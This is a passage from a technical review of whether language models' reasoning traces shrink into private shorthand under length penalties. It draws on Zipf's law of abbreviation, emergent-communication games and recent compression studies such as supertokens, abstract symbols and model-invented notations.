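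That conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because Chaabouni and colleagues had already obtained the law of abbreviation with an ordinary listener. They used a fixed penalty per symbol, which still applied when accuracy dropped. The two experiments suggest that a persistent length penalty can be enough to produce the law, but that the code becomes much shorter when the listener also benefits from early information.

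The trained reader of a trace is closer to the ordinary listener than to the impatient one. Outcome-based training scores only the final answer, so useful results can come late in the trace. The closest equivalent to an impatient listener would be cutting traces off at random points and rewarding the model for answering correctly from what it had written so far. A length limit has a slight effect of this kind, because a model that reaches the limit before finishing gets no credit.

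The original messages and reasoning traces also both contain padding. Removing the useless symbols from the messages would shorten them to about a ninth of their length without changing the code. Similarly, Massoli and colleagues saw a compression penalty remove conversational filler and repeated checks from traces.

The comparison has limits. These networks were LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. A transformer can look back at any earlier token, so the position of information matters less. The listener in the game also uses extra symbols only to tell messages apart, whereas a reasoning model can use extra tokens for computation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces, like the messages, grew longer when length was not penalized, but the cause may well have been different.

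### Noise and built-in expectations

Long messages can be a disadvantage even without an explicit penalty on length. Human speakers, for example, have limited memories and more chances to lose track during a long utterance. Ueda and Washio (2021), in *On the Relationship between Zipf’s Law of Abbreviation and Interfering Noise*, tested whether this kind of internal difficulty would shorten the networks' messages. They used 256 inputs and added random noise during training in one of three places: the speaker's running summary, the listener's running summary or the message itself.

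The measure is a correlation that is positive when common inputs get longer messages and negative when they get shorter ones, as the law of abbreviation predicts. Without noise it was 0.33. Noise in the speaker reduced it to 0.11 at moderate levels and to 0.01 at the highest level, which removed the preference for long messages on common inputs but did not create a preference for short ones. Noise in the listener left the correlation between 0.27 and 0.28, and noise in the message left it between 0.24 and 0.26.

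Ueda and Washio think that noise builds up in the speaker as it writes, which makes long, consistent messages difficult. The listener could forget the beginning of a message without much harm because the useful symbols were near the end. Noise in the message itself made the code more redundant, as information theory predicts for an unreliable channel. The evidence is modest because only 6 of 32 runs succeeded at the highest level of speaker noise, and all the noise experiments included a mild penalty on very long messages to help the networks learn.

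The result for speaker noise probably doesn't apply to reasoning traces, because the LSTM speaker receives its input only once and has to hold it in memory while generating output. A transformer can access the question again at every step, and its earlier tokens stay unchanged.

*Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE* (2023) offers another explanation for the long messages. It argues that the usual training objective contains a hidden and unnatural prior, which is an assumption about which messages are likely before the speaker has seen any input. For example, a prior that treats every possible message as equally likely pulls the code towards long messages, even though it isn't defined in terms of length. With 39 ordinary symbols and a maximum length of 30, about 97% of all possible messages have the maximum length, because there are so many ways to fill 30 places.

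Language models have a very different prior, learned from human text, that favours familiar phrases over odd strings. The networks in the game started with no familiar phrases, so their codes could change more freely than a reasoning trace can.

### Repeated references by language models

*Talk Less, Interact Better* (Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi, 2024) tested whether language models that handle both text and images shorten repeated references in conversation, as people do, without special training. The models played a game in which one player describes pictures so that the other can pick them out, and the same pictures keep coming back. People's descriptions get shorter as the game goes on. The models did not shorten theirs spontaneously, although some could when strongly instructed to. Some also understood a human partner's increasingly short descriptions well, so the difficulty was more in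 producing short forms than in understanding them.

These models predate most of today's reasoning systems, so the result is best treated as a finding about earlier systems. In 2025, Hua, Artzi and Evan Wang fine-tuned language models on examples of convention formation, in which later mentions of a thing are shorter than the first. The fine-tuned models became much better at forming their own conventions. The earlier failure therefore came from how developers had trained the models, and ordinary training could correct it.

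Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, explain why the habit was missing. A language model learns to predict the next token, which doesn't make long messages more effortful for it than short ones. It copies the lengths of its training text. Later training on human preferences can lengthen its answers, because raters tend to find longer answers more helpful. Human text contains many examples of people shortening repeated names, but training on them was evidently not enough to make the models do the same in the game.

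That description no longer fits models trained with length penalties, which add the missing pressure to be brief. But a penalty on the length of a reasoning trace need not affect how a model refers to things in conversation. A model that keeps writing out full descriptions for a human partner may still abbreviate in its trace, where it has a reason to be brief and a reader that needs less explanation.

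### When the writer is the reader

In the plant experiment, removing the partner also removed any use for the names. People who played alone against the clock never had to read what they had entered, so they lost nothing by calling everything "zop". A model writing a trace has no partner either, but it does have to use what it wrote. If it gives two quantities the same name and later confuses them, its answer will be wrong. There can therefore still be pressure for accuracy without a partner, as long as the answer depends on the trace.

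But the pressure is weaker than in the plant game because the surrounding text often makes an ambiguous name clear. A person reading the same trace might misread the name far more often than the model does, but that would not affect the reward.

The network experiments described here all used separate networks as speaker and listener, whereas a language model normally fills both roles. Galke and Raviv review simulations that tied each speaker to a listener to form one agent. In those simulations, larger groups developed more systematic codes, as larger groups of people do. This finding concerns the structure of the codes, not their length, and each agent still had to communicate with others. A network that writes only for itself lacks that reason to develop a systematic code.

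The experiments support part of the shorthand view. A penalty for length matters most, since without one both people and networks wrote long messages whenever length helped the reader. A reader is also necessary, because it stops the writer from using one short form for everything, but the writer can fill that role. The experiments don't give a reason to expect a rapid change. People kept inferior names once those names worked, and the networks that found short codes had no earlier language to abandon.

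The human studies also suggest that a trace can become hard to follow without any new code. In the 1968 and 1989 experiments, people wrote notes for themselves in ordinary English, with no reason to hide anything. Other people understood these notes less well than notes written for an audience, because the writers had left out whatever they expected to fill in themselves.

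## Whether models abbreviate in their reasoning

A trace can get shorter in three ways, and people often call all of them abbreviation. Suppose a model would normally write "The remainder is 3, so the number is not divisible by 7." It could shorten a word and write "rmdr" for "remainder". It could drop words that the reader can restore and write "remainder 3, so not divisible". Or it could omit the remainder step and write only the conclusion. Only "rmdr" would count as evidence for Zipf's law of abbreviation, which is about word length. Dropping words can even weaken the tendency for frequent words to be shorter, because "the" and "is" are among the shortest and most frequent words in English.

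Each change affects a different factor in the length of a trace:

$$\text{tokens} = \text{steps} \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{step}} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{word}}.$$

A falling token count doesn't by itself show that a model has begun to abbreviate words, because the model may be writing fewer steps or fewer words per step. A trace with 100 steps, 12 words per step and 1.25 tokens per word has 1,500 tokens. If training reduces it to 60 steps of 10 words, it has 750 tokens, but the average word still takes 1.25 tokens.

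### Clipped names in DeepSeek-V3.2

1a3orn looked for the beginnings of a compressed language in DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning traces on logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals. Anyone can generate new puzzles of this kind, so the ones used in the test are very unlikely to be in the model's training data.

The traces start in fairly complete sentences and become clipped as they go on. Forms of "to be", such as "is" and "are", become rarer, and more punctuation marks have no space after them, as in "1,2,3,4", though both are crude measures. The clipped style may be shorthand produced by the length penalty DeepSeek used to train this model.

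The model also shortened the animals' names, which doesn't fit that reading. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, but "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. "Cat", "Ct", "Bird" and "Bd" are one token each. Together, the four short names have 8 letters instead of 14 but take 6 tokens instead of 4. When 1a3orn restored the full words in a later passage of 92 tokens, the count fell to 89.

1a3orn attributes the shortened names to imitation of hurried human notes, because writing "Dg" saves a person a keystroke but doesn't reduce the number of tokens the model uses.

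This is good evidence about where the clipped names came from, but it comes from one kind of puzzle, one model and one tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). A passage with longer names might have given the opposite result. The later part of a trace may also contain fewer verbs simply because the model has moved from restating the question to listing possible orderings.

The case against the length penalty as an explanation is weaker. Although the clipped names don't save tokens, the same traces also omit words like "is", which normally does save a token. If hurried notes are shorter than full prose on balance, a length penalty could reinforce the whole style, including the clipped names. Under a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the three extra tokens in 1a3orn's passage would lower the reward by only 0.0003, far too little for training to remove them quickly. The style could therefore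 be human in origin and still be common because of the penalty.

### Asking for brevity

In early 2025, before most developers trained models to keep their traces short, researchers tried prompting them to reason briefly. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) gave 31 instructions to five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three sets of mathematics problems. One instruction asked for abbreviated words and another for bad grammar, so the experiment comes close to comparing shortening words with dropping them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abbreviated words by removing vowels, as in "grp f ntgrs" for "group of integers".

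The table gives averages over the 15 combinations of model and problem set.

| Instruction | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 398 | 79.7% |
| Be concise | 312 | 80.3% |
| Abbreviate words as much as possible | 244 | 74.5% |
| Use no spaces or line breaks | 224 | 75.9% |
| Do not use proper grammar | 176 | 76.5% |
| Give only the final answer | 28 | 44.0% |

Abbreviating words took more tokens than dropping grammar in all 15 combinations, 38% more on average, and was less accurate in 10 of them. The worst case was GPT-4o mini on GSM8K, which scored 94.6% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 91.0% with bad grammar and 72.8% with abbreviated words. Abbreviations probably took more tokens for the same reason as "Dg". A tokenizer usually has a single token for a common word like "integers", but the model has to spell "ntgrs" with several tokens.

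The comparison is confounded because instructions about form also changed the content. The ban on spaces and line breaks reduced the token count by 44%, far more than missing spaces could explain. The models evidently responded to any such instruction by writing less. Some of the difference between abbreviations and bad grammar may therefore come from the number of reasoning steps.

Lee and colleagues focused more on how accuracy varies with length. They found that most of the instructions fell on nearly the same curve, whether they asked for bullet points, Chinese or a word limit. They proposed that every question has a "token complexity" for a given model, a number of tokens below which the model gets it wrong and above which it gets it right. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold was about 53 tokens, and all but two of the 31 instructions gave results that fit it.

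Across models and problem sets, the thresholds classified between 90% and 97% of the results correctly. These figures overstate the thresholds' predictive power, because the researchers chose each threshold after seeing the results it classified. For a question that a model nearly always solves, a rule that always predicts success would do about as well. Still, the shared curve is hard to reconcile with the idea that clever wording would let these models reason in far fewer tokens. It fits better with the view that a trace needs a certain number of tokens to carry out the computation.

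Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) obtained larger token savings in *Chain of Draft* by asking the model for at most five words per step and showing it a few handwritten examples. In one example, a boy has 20 lollipops, gives some to a friend and has 12 left. The draft solves the equation 20 − x = 12. It saves tokens by leaving out the story and the explanation of each operation, and it contains no shortened words.

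With the examples, GPT-4o's average response on GSM8K fell from 205 tokens to 44, and its accuracy fell from 95.4% to 91.1%. Without them, its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 84.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 90.4% to 65.5%, close to the 61.9% it scored with no reasoning at all. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too few drafts of this kind in training. If so, the remedy was to train models to write briefly, which developers have since done with length penalties.

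### What a length penalty removes

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, counted particular words as a length penalty took effect, so their experiment gives some information about wording as well as length. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters with a target of $L_t = 4{,}000$ tokens. A correct trace of $\ell$ tokens earned

$$1 - \lambda \max\left(0,\; \frac{\ell}{L_t} - 1\right),$$

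and a wrong one earned −1 whatever its length. With $\lambda$ at its starting value of 0.1, a correct trace of 12,000 tokens earned 0.8. The training program raised $\lambda$ when the average trace was over the target and lowered it when the average was under. By about step 450, $\lambda$ had fallen almost to zero, but the traces stayed short.

The average response to AIME competition problems fell from 16,900 tokens to 6,200. The table shows how the use of three groups of words changed, assuming the published counts are averages per response.

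| Words | Count before | Count after | Per 1,000 tokens before | Per 1,000 tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning ("first", "step") | 30.5 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Summing up ("so", "therefore") | 63.5 | 26 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Rethinking ("wait", "recheck") | 9.4 | 3.7 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Li and colleagues interpret the fall in planning words as a move from explicit to implicit planning. But most of the fall occurred because the responses got shorter. If planning words had kept their original rate, about 11 would have remained instead of 9. The other two groups of words became slightly more common per 1,000 tokens. A model switching to telegraphic prose should have dropped words like "so" and "therefore" early, and this one didn't. The counts suggest that it wrote fewer steps in much the same style. They can't rule out other changes in wording, since nobody counted articles, verbs or clipped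 words.

Across four mathematics competitions, the model's responses became 63% shorter while its accuracy rose from 33.1% to 33.9%, so it didn't need much of the text that was lost. But for a stronger model with 4 billion parameters, a target of 8,000 tokens shortened responses by 38% and lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 70.1%.

A harsher penalty on a smaller model shows more clearly that traces can get shorter by losing reasoning. In the *Selective Latent Thinking* experiment described earlier, a small model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 53.9% to 35.6% as its traces shrank to 29.4 tokens. The researchers didn't record which words disappeared, but losing the sentences around the equations probably doesn't explain the drop. When they trained the same kind of model on solutions written as bare equations, it solved 52.8% of the problems with an average of 25.2 tokens.

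The model could therefore reason accurately in a very compact notation. The sentences around the equations added almost nothing to accuracy. Yet the length penalty produced traces that were slightly longer than the equations alone and much less accurate. The penalty must have removed or damaged parts of the calculation, not just the words around it.

The same researchers also tried replacing short stretches of a trace with single vectors, which are lists of numbers that the network could read but people could not. On problems with large numbers, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 54.7% to 17.3% when they chose the stretches at random, but only to 51.8% when they left every number in the trace as text. Leaving the numbers as text also compressed the traces much less, so the gap exaggerates the numbers' importance. Still, this result and the one for bare equations both suggest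 that removing connecting words harms accuracy less than removing intermediate results.

If models used denser wording under a strong length penalty, their accuracy should stay about the same as their traces shrink. *Implicit Compression Regularization* reports that accuracy fell instead for a model with 4 billion parameters. On seven sets of mathematics problems, outcome-based training without a length penalty averaged 5,689 tokens and 69.5% accuracy. The averages were 4,712 tokens and 66.3% with a penalty based on fixed length limits, and 2,993 tokens and 60.3% with one that compared the lengths of responses to the same question. These runs were short by a large developer's standards, so denser wording might still emerge with much more training.

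### Penalties on words and penalties on steps

An ordinary length penalty treats all tokens alike, so a model can shorten its output by changing either its wording or its reasoning. Two training methods from 2026 are more selective. One, described in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), lowers the reward for a correct response that contains many words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm". The developers used it for a version of their model meant to answer without long deliberation, but not for traces in the model's thinking mode.

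Near the end of training, an average mathematics response contained 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The rate per 1,000 characters was 0.21, compared with 0.75. Together, these figures imply that the responses were also shorter, at about 2,900 characters instead of 9,700. Unlike the general length penalty, this penalty targeted particular words and clearly changed how often the model used them. But it led the model to use the words less and gave it no reason to shorten them.

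*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides a trace into steps of roughly equal length and measures how much each step raises the probability of the correct answer. It distributes the length penalty according to these contributions, so a wordy step that advances the solution can be penalized less than a terse one that doesn't. Under such a reward, a model would gain more from cutting useless steps than from expressing useful ones in shorthand.

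### Terse traces from frontier models

The strongest models may behave differently from the small ones in these experiments. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning text from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and two Claude models on mathematics, science and programming. The companies hide these models' real traces, so the researchers used substitute text. They checked this kind of text against the real traces of two open models and found that the vocabulary overlapped substantially and the structure was broadly similar.

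Astra wrote the shortest reasoning and solved 93.8% of the competition problems, the highest share of the four. Its text was also the hardest to shrink with zlib, a standard compression program, on all three kinds of task. Text that is hard to compress has few repeated patterns, so this fits the idea that Astra's text is dense. But zlib works by referring back to earlier passages, and a short text has fewer of them, so some of the difference may come from length alone.

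The researchers' side-by-side excerpts are more informative. In one problem, each model had to subtract one equation from another to find that three unknowns add up to 3. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote five equations to get there, and Sol wrote three. Astra wrote "Subtract first two gives (b-c)(a+b+c-3)=0 so sum3."

Two of the three changes are visible here. Astra omitted the intermediate equations and the reason it could ignore the factor b − c, which is that b and c are different. It also dropped words, since a full sentence would have said that the sum is 3. But it spelled out the words it did write, both here and in the other two excerpts, where it checked a division and counted the electrons in a molecule. "Verify", "construct" and "average" all appear in full. In the electron count, Astra again skipped a step, writing 48+18+36=102 without first noting that carbon contributes four electrons per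 atom, hydrogen one and oxygen six.

Three excerpts are too few to establish that Astra never clips words, and the researchers chose them to illustrate compactness. But they show that a trace can look like code to an outsider even when it contains hardly any new vocabulary. Luo and colleagues found that Astra did broadly the same kinds of work as the other models, such as planning and checking, but explored fewer alternatives and wrote out fewer elementary calculations. This fits OpenAI's explanation that Astra has less need to write out its reasoning.

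Omitted steps make a trace harder to use for a reader who can't reconstruct them. When the researchers gave Astra's reasoning to other models, the stronger ones used it with little loss of accuracy, but weaker ones sometimes failed to give an answer that the text already contained. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) reports a similar problem with dense prompts. Models often wrote more reasoning tokens when the prompt was more strongly compressed, although mild compression sometimes led them to write fewer. A model that writes too densely could therefore use up some of the tokens it saved when it has to work out what it meant.

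### How to test the law directly

None of these studies measured the relation between frequency and length that defines the law of abbreviation. A direct test would list the expressions in a large set of traces, including names and the recurring stock phrases that Zhao and colleagues found, and compare how often each occurs with how many tokens it takes. A rank correlation such as Kendall's tau would suit this test because it uses only the order of the values. Tau is the number of pairs of expressions in which the more frequent one is longer, minus the number in which it is shorter, divided by the total number of pairs.

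Suppose four expressions occur 40, 20, 10 and 5 times and take 1, 3, 2 and 4 tokens. Of the six pairs, five follow the law and one breaks it, so the correlation is (1 − 5)/6, or about −0.67. A perfect match with the law would give −1.

That correlation would be almost meaningless alone, because tokenizers already abbreviate common words. Developers usually create the token list by merging frequent character sequences in a sample of text, so common words become single tokens before the model is trained. Nearly any English text would therefore produce a negative correlation. The test should instead follow one model through successive checkpoints, copies saved during training. The tokenizer stays the same throughout, so a change in the correlation can't come from the token list.

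The correlation can also mislead in the opposite direction, because it could weaken as a model's abbreviations improve. *On the class of coding optimality of human languages* (2025) argues that compression explains the law of abbreviation in human languages, but human alphabets are much smaller than a token list. With 131,072 tokens, an ideal code could give each of its 131,072 most common meanings a single token. Those meanings would all have the same length regardless of frequency, so the correlation could weaken as a model approached such a code.

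A second measure avoids this problem by tracking the average number of tokens per mention. For each meaning $m$, let $p_m$ be its share of all mentions and $l_m$ the average length of the forms that the model uses for it, and let primes mark the values at a later checkpoint. The change in the overall average is then

$$\sum_m p'_m l'_m - \sum_m p_m l_m = \sum_m p'_m (l'_m - l_m) + \sum_m (p'_m - p_m)\, l_m.$$

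The sum with $l'_m - l_m$ measures abbreviation, meaning shorter forms for the same things. The other sum measures changes in what the model mentions. Suppose a four-token name makes up 30% of mentions and everything else takes one token, so the average is 1.9 tokens per mention. The average falls to 1.3 if the model shortens the name to two tokens, but also if it keeps the full name and uses it for only 10% of mentions. Only the first case is abbreviation, and the formula separates the two.

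The same measurements on the model's final answers would be a useful comparison, since the answers share the traces' tokenizer and subject matter but are written for a human reader. The comparison is necessary because letters such as x and n are short and frequent in any mathematical solution, including a textbook's, so a trace full of them isn't evidence of private shorthand. If length pressure on the trace causes the short forms, forms should shorten more in traces than in answers and, as the shorthand view predicts, more with a length penalty than without one.

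Comparing the model's reasoning with human notes on similar problems would help to identify imitation. If the model copies human habits, its clipped forms should resemble those in the notes and save letters whether or not they save tokens. If it has adapted to its own tokenizer, its new forms should save more tokens under that tokenizer than under another model's. The animal puzzles show a hint of the first pattern, but they were poorly suited to testing for the second because a name like "Dog" is already one token, so shortening it could not save any.

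A better puzzle would use invented names of four or five tokens each and vary how often the solution requires them. Some events could appear in 24 clues and others in 8, like the two plants in the experiment with human players. A model that followed the law would shorten the frequent names most. If it shortened every name equally, that would suggest a general clipped style. If it shortened none but skipped clues, it would have saved tokens by omitting steps.

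Researchers could try this puzzle without training a new model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has an adjustable effort level, and a lower setting corresponds to a larger penalty per token during training. If it used shorter names at effort 25 than at effort 100, that would be a first sign that length pressure affects its word choice. DeepSeek-V3.2 and its Speciale variant, which had a reduced length penalty, offer another comparison, although any other differences in their training could also affect the result.

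## What happens when models are given shorter symbols

If reasoning traces were already an efficient code, new short symbols would save very little. Several research groups have tested this by giving models such symbols or asking models to invent them, and the savings range from a few per cent to more than 90%. The shorthand view is about what a model would do without this help, so it matters how much of each code people supplied.

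### Single tokens for stock phrases

Zhao and colleagues started from phrases that models repeat in their traces, such as "Let's check" and "Wait, hold on". Ordinary tokenizers don't let a token run across a space, so "Let's check" takes three tokens however often a model writes it. They dropped this rule, collected traces from each model, and ran the usual procedure for building a token list, which repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into one. After filtering the results, they added the 250 most frequent "supertokens" to the model's list of 151,669 tokens. They then re-encoded example traces with the longer list and trained the model on them, adjusting only the new entries and four of the network's layers.

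In 10,000 traces from the open model QwQ-32B, phrases with a supertoken covered 15.2% of token positions. Outside these phrases, mean entropy was 1.27 bits per token. Within a phrase, after the first token, it was 33% lower for two-token phrases and 79% lower, at about 0.27 bits, for phrases of 16 tokens or more. Three-token phrases were an exception, with slightly higher entropy than the surrounding text.

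Long merged phrases are rare, however. Opening tokens took up 7.0% of positions and later tokens 8.2%, so the average merged phrase was about 2.2 tokens long. The later tokens averaged 1.03 bits, not far below 1.27. Most merges therefore join pairs such as a comma and "so".

These proportions also limit how much merging can shorten the trace. Zhao and colleagues calculate a maximum saving of 14.3%, but they count nearly every token in a merged phrase as removable. Each merged phrase still takes up one token, so merging can remove at most 8.2% of the trace.

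Re-encoding the traces with 1,000 merges would save about 28% of their tokens without the filter and about 10% with it. The filter kept phrases that begin with a capital letter or a comma, along with a few patterns of punctuation and digits, and discarded pairs such as "is the" and "of the". Much of the unfiltered saving therefore comes from ordinary English. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which tokens that cross spaces saved up to 33% on general text, so the 28% doesn't show that traces are unusually wordy.

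Larger potential savings can also be harder to achieve. In one run without the filter, the merges should have saved 17.7%, but early in training the outputs became 25% longer and average accuracy fell from 63% to 40%. The model had two ways to write the same thing and didn't use either consistently. For example, it could write a space and a zero as one token or two.

With the filter, traces became 8.1% shorter on average across three models and five sets of mathematics problems. Training on the same examples without supertokens shortened them by only 0.5%, so the new symbols account for nearly all of the change. The researchers tested whether accuracy stayed within two percentage points of its original level. Of the 15 combinations of model and problem set, three passed and 11 were inconclusive, including all six that used 30-question AIME contests. In the remaining one, a 70-billion-parameter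 model's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 74.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

An 8.1% shorter trace also means 8.1% fewer passes through the network. On the computation view, those passes could have been useful even though the words were predictable. The three clear results suggest that most were not useful, but the other tests are too imprecise to settle this.

LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only small additions to the network, gave a different result. Supertokens made up 10% to 13% of one model's output, but its traces had no fewer tokens than before, and some had more. Since each supertoken stands for at least two old tokens, the model must have been writing more text. This might be because the model needed a certain number of passes, or because it had been fine-tuned less well.

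A model can't make its own supertokens, because reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of tokens without adding any to the fixed list. It could at most give an existing token a new use, such as writing a rare symbol in place of "let's check". But training can reinforce that use only if the model happens to try it, and the symbol already has another meaning. A supertoken avoids this difficulty because it has its own entry in the list. The software can also turn it back into the full phrase for a human reader.

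### Phrases with changing names and numbers

A supertoken can replace only text that repeats exactly. A model solving school problems might write "Leo has 17 pencils left" and later "Maya has 4 notebooks left". With 50 names, 100 numbers and 40 objects, this pattern alone produces 200,000 different sentences, which is more than the number of tokens in QwQ-32B's vocabulary.

In *Abstract What Varies, Reuse Longer Patterns*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) look for the patterns instead. Their program turns sentences into templates by replacing names, numbers and formulas with empty slots, then groups templates that have similar wording. It works out how to shorten one example from each group, applies the same edit to the others, and puts each sentence's own details back. The researchers then train a model on the shortened traces.

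The 1,500 largest groups covered between 72.7% and 98.8% of the eligible training text, depending on the model and the problems. Far less of the text is exact repetition, because this figure includes the names and numbers in the slots and a group can contain sentences that are only similar. The table shows a more informative measure, the number of tokens that 100 editing rules removed from traces the program hadn't used to find the rules.

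| What counts as a repeated phrase | School problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.66% | 0.37% |
| Same template | 13.19% | 17.07% |
| Similar templates, grouped | 22.61% | 24.55% |

Traces evidently repeat patterns far more than exact words. But these edits delete words, so unlike supertokens, they can lose information. With 1,500 rules, deletion shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K traces by 46% and lowered its accuracy from 91.1% to 85.1%. When a stronger model rewrote the templates instead, the average trace fell from 253 tokens to 156, and accuracy fell only to 89.8%. With supertokens, the 7-billion-parameter model used 208 tokens and scored 88.9%.

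The fixed token list doesn't prevent this kind of saving. The tokens for "Leo: 17 left" already exist, so a model under a length penalty could learn to write it without help. It's less clear how much shorter other traces would get, because Wang and colleagues used traces from older chat models, partly on school problems whose questions also follow templates.

### Sixty-four symbols without meanings

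In the experiment described earlier, Ramji and colleagues replaced all the words in the reasoning with meaningless tokens. Their method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, adds 64 reserved tokens to the model's vocabulary. Before it answers, the model writes a sequence of up to 128 tokens, all drawn from those 64.

Each round of training has two stages. In one, each example contains a question, a solution in words, a string of the new symbols and the answer, and the model can use the solution only through the symbols when it produces the answer. In the other, the model writes a string of symbols from the question alone, and the researchers train it on that string followed by the correct answer. The symbols are random in the first round, and the model chooses them in later rounds. Three rounds prepare the model for reinforcement learning, in which another language model scores its answers.

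On MATH-500, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 90.8% with an average of 144 tokens, including the answer. The same model trained to reason in words scored 92.6% with 1,671 tokens, or 11.6 times as many.

Much of that saving doesn't depend on the symbols. Another method, which trains a model while gradually deleting its written steps, scored 88.6% with 169 tokens. That is slightly better than the result with symbols before reinforcement learning, which the other method didn't use. But the symbols and their order do affect accuracy. A model with blank tokens instead scored only 78.6%, and shuffling the symbols lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, about what the original model scored without this training.

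The saving was proportionally smaller on AIME 2025, where the model used 3,438 tokens instead of 9,343, or 2.7 times fewer, and scored 24.4% instead of 25.6%. At most 128 of those tokens could be abstract symbols. The other 3,300 or so came afterwards, in the part of the output where the model could use ordinary language. Stating an AIME answer, a whole number below 1,000, doesn't take that many tokens, so the model was very probably still working through these problems in words.

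Each symbol can also carry less information than an ordinary token, at most 6 bits for a choice among 64 symbols compared with about 17 for a choice from a full vocabulary. Performance levelled off or declined slightly when the set was enlarged beyond 64 symbols, up to 512. The traces therefore can't be shorter because each symbol holds more bits. Either the model needed much less information than its prose contained, or it did more of the computation inside the network.

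### A power law without abbreviation

Ramji and colleagues counted how often the model used each symbol. The symbols started with equal frequencies, but after training a few were very common and many were rare, roughly following a power law. The researchers compare this pattern to Zipf's law and take it as a sign that the model reuses symbols for recurring concepts. The pattern was weaker in a model that had skipped the preparatory loop. During reinforcement learning, one symbol came to dominate.

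The pattern resembles the rank-frequency law. It can't be the law of abbreviation, because every symbol is exactly one token long. If symbol $i$ has frequency $p_i$ and length $l_i = 1$, the average length is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{64} p_i l_i = \sum_{i=1}^{64} p_i = 1,$$

whatever the frequencies are. Swapping the most common symbol with the rarest throughout every trace would leave the number of tokens unchanged. A test of abbreviation would have to ask whether the model expresses common ideas with one symbol and rare ones with several, which requires knowing what the symbols mean.

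A power law isn't the most efficient way to use symbols of equal length. Each of the 64 symbols would carry 6 bits if the model used them all equally often and unpredictably, but at most about 4.9 bits if their frequencies fell exactly as one over their rank. The same information would then take at least 23% more symbols. The uneven frequencies may reflect reuse of concepts, as Ramji and colleagues suggest, but random copying can produce the same pattern, as noted earlier, so the pattern doesn't show that the symbols have clear meanings.

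### Notations that models invent

The symbols in Abstract Chain-of-Thought got their uses from training. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Pei, Huang and Wang (2026) instead asked models to invent notations, leaving the models themselves unchanged. According to the paper's plain-language summary on the conference site, the aim was to find notations that suit the models, whether or not people can read them.

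The method, called CLSR, gives a model solved problems and prompts it to design a symbolic language that uses as few tokens as possible without losing accuracy. The model writes the language as a card that lists symbols, grammar and rules. Other runs of the model try the card on new questions, and a program selects the short, correct answers. The model is given these answers when it revises the cards, and the best cards carry over unchanged to the next generation. After five generations, the model chooses from the remaining cards for each new question. The "agents" in this process are separate runs of a language model, so the writer and reader of a notation are often the same model, as with a reasoning trace.

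An 8-billion-parameter model using these notations needed 257 tokens on MATH-500 instead of 878, and its accuracy barely changed (86.8% instead of 87.2%). On AIME problems, the percentage reduction was again smaller, from 4,234 tokens to 2,361, and accuracy fell from 46.1% to 43.7%. These counts leave out the cards, which add 500 to 2,000 tokens of input each. A model processes input much faster than it generates output, and the software can store a card's processed form for reuse, but for a single short question the card can be longer than the text it eliminates.

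Pei and colleagues report that successful notations drop the narrative and keep variables, subgoal markers and signs that a result has been checked. They describe this as least effort and acknowledge that the models already knew mathematical notation and human abbreviations. Inventing notations also helped less than the comparison with ordinary prose suggests. On GSM8K, the same model scored 90.3% with 107 tokens using human-designed compact formats, and 91.2% with 89 tokens using the invented ones.

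Models did best with notations they had invented themselves. A notation from a different model usually led to shorter but less accurate answers, especially if that model was weaker. People matching colours to names showed the same preference for their own notes. This is modest evidence that a notation can suit one model's habits, even when its rules are written out for any model to follow.

### A format that people designed

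In *ORION* (2025), Tanmay, Aggarwal and colleagues designed the format themselves. They called it Mentalese, after the philosophical idea that people think in an inner symbolic language. Each step consists only of a named operation and an expression, as in "SOLVE1: w = 70 / 5.5;". GPT-4.1 wrote about 40,000 solutions in this format, and the researchers trained small models (1.5 billion parameters) on them.

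That training shortened the traces but lowered average accuracy by 35.5 percentage points. On MATH-500, one model's traces fell from 2,545 tokens to 156, and its accuracy fell from 77% to 38%. The researchers think the format forced the model to follow a single line of reasoning, without the "wait" and "but" that let it change course. Outcome-based reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 75% and lengthened the traces to only 301 tokens.

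The saving was even larger on AIME 2024, where the average length fell from 7,481 tokens to 571 with about the same accuracy. The original model failed on four fifths of these problems and its average length was close to the limit of 8,000 tokens, so much of the saving probably came from making failed attempts shorter.

The model kept the compact format during reinforcement learning only under a tight limit on length. When Tanmay and colleagues allowed 4,000 or 8,000 tokens per output, the model drifted back to its old wordy style. They attribute this to training rewarding long traces that were sometimes correct. They therefore set the limit at 1,000 tokens when the reward depended only on correctness, and at 2,000 when they added a small bonus for shorter correct answers.

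### From imposed codes to ordinary training

The table compares the savings on MATH-500 because all five studies include it. The models and their original traces differ, so the rows aren't a ranking of the methods.

| Method | Where the code came from | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supertokens | A program merged the model's own phrases | 4,441 → 4,183 | 80.6% → 80.5% |
| Shortened templates | A program found patterns and another model rewrote them | 566 → 396 | 68.0% → 65.4% |
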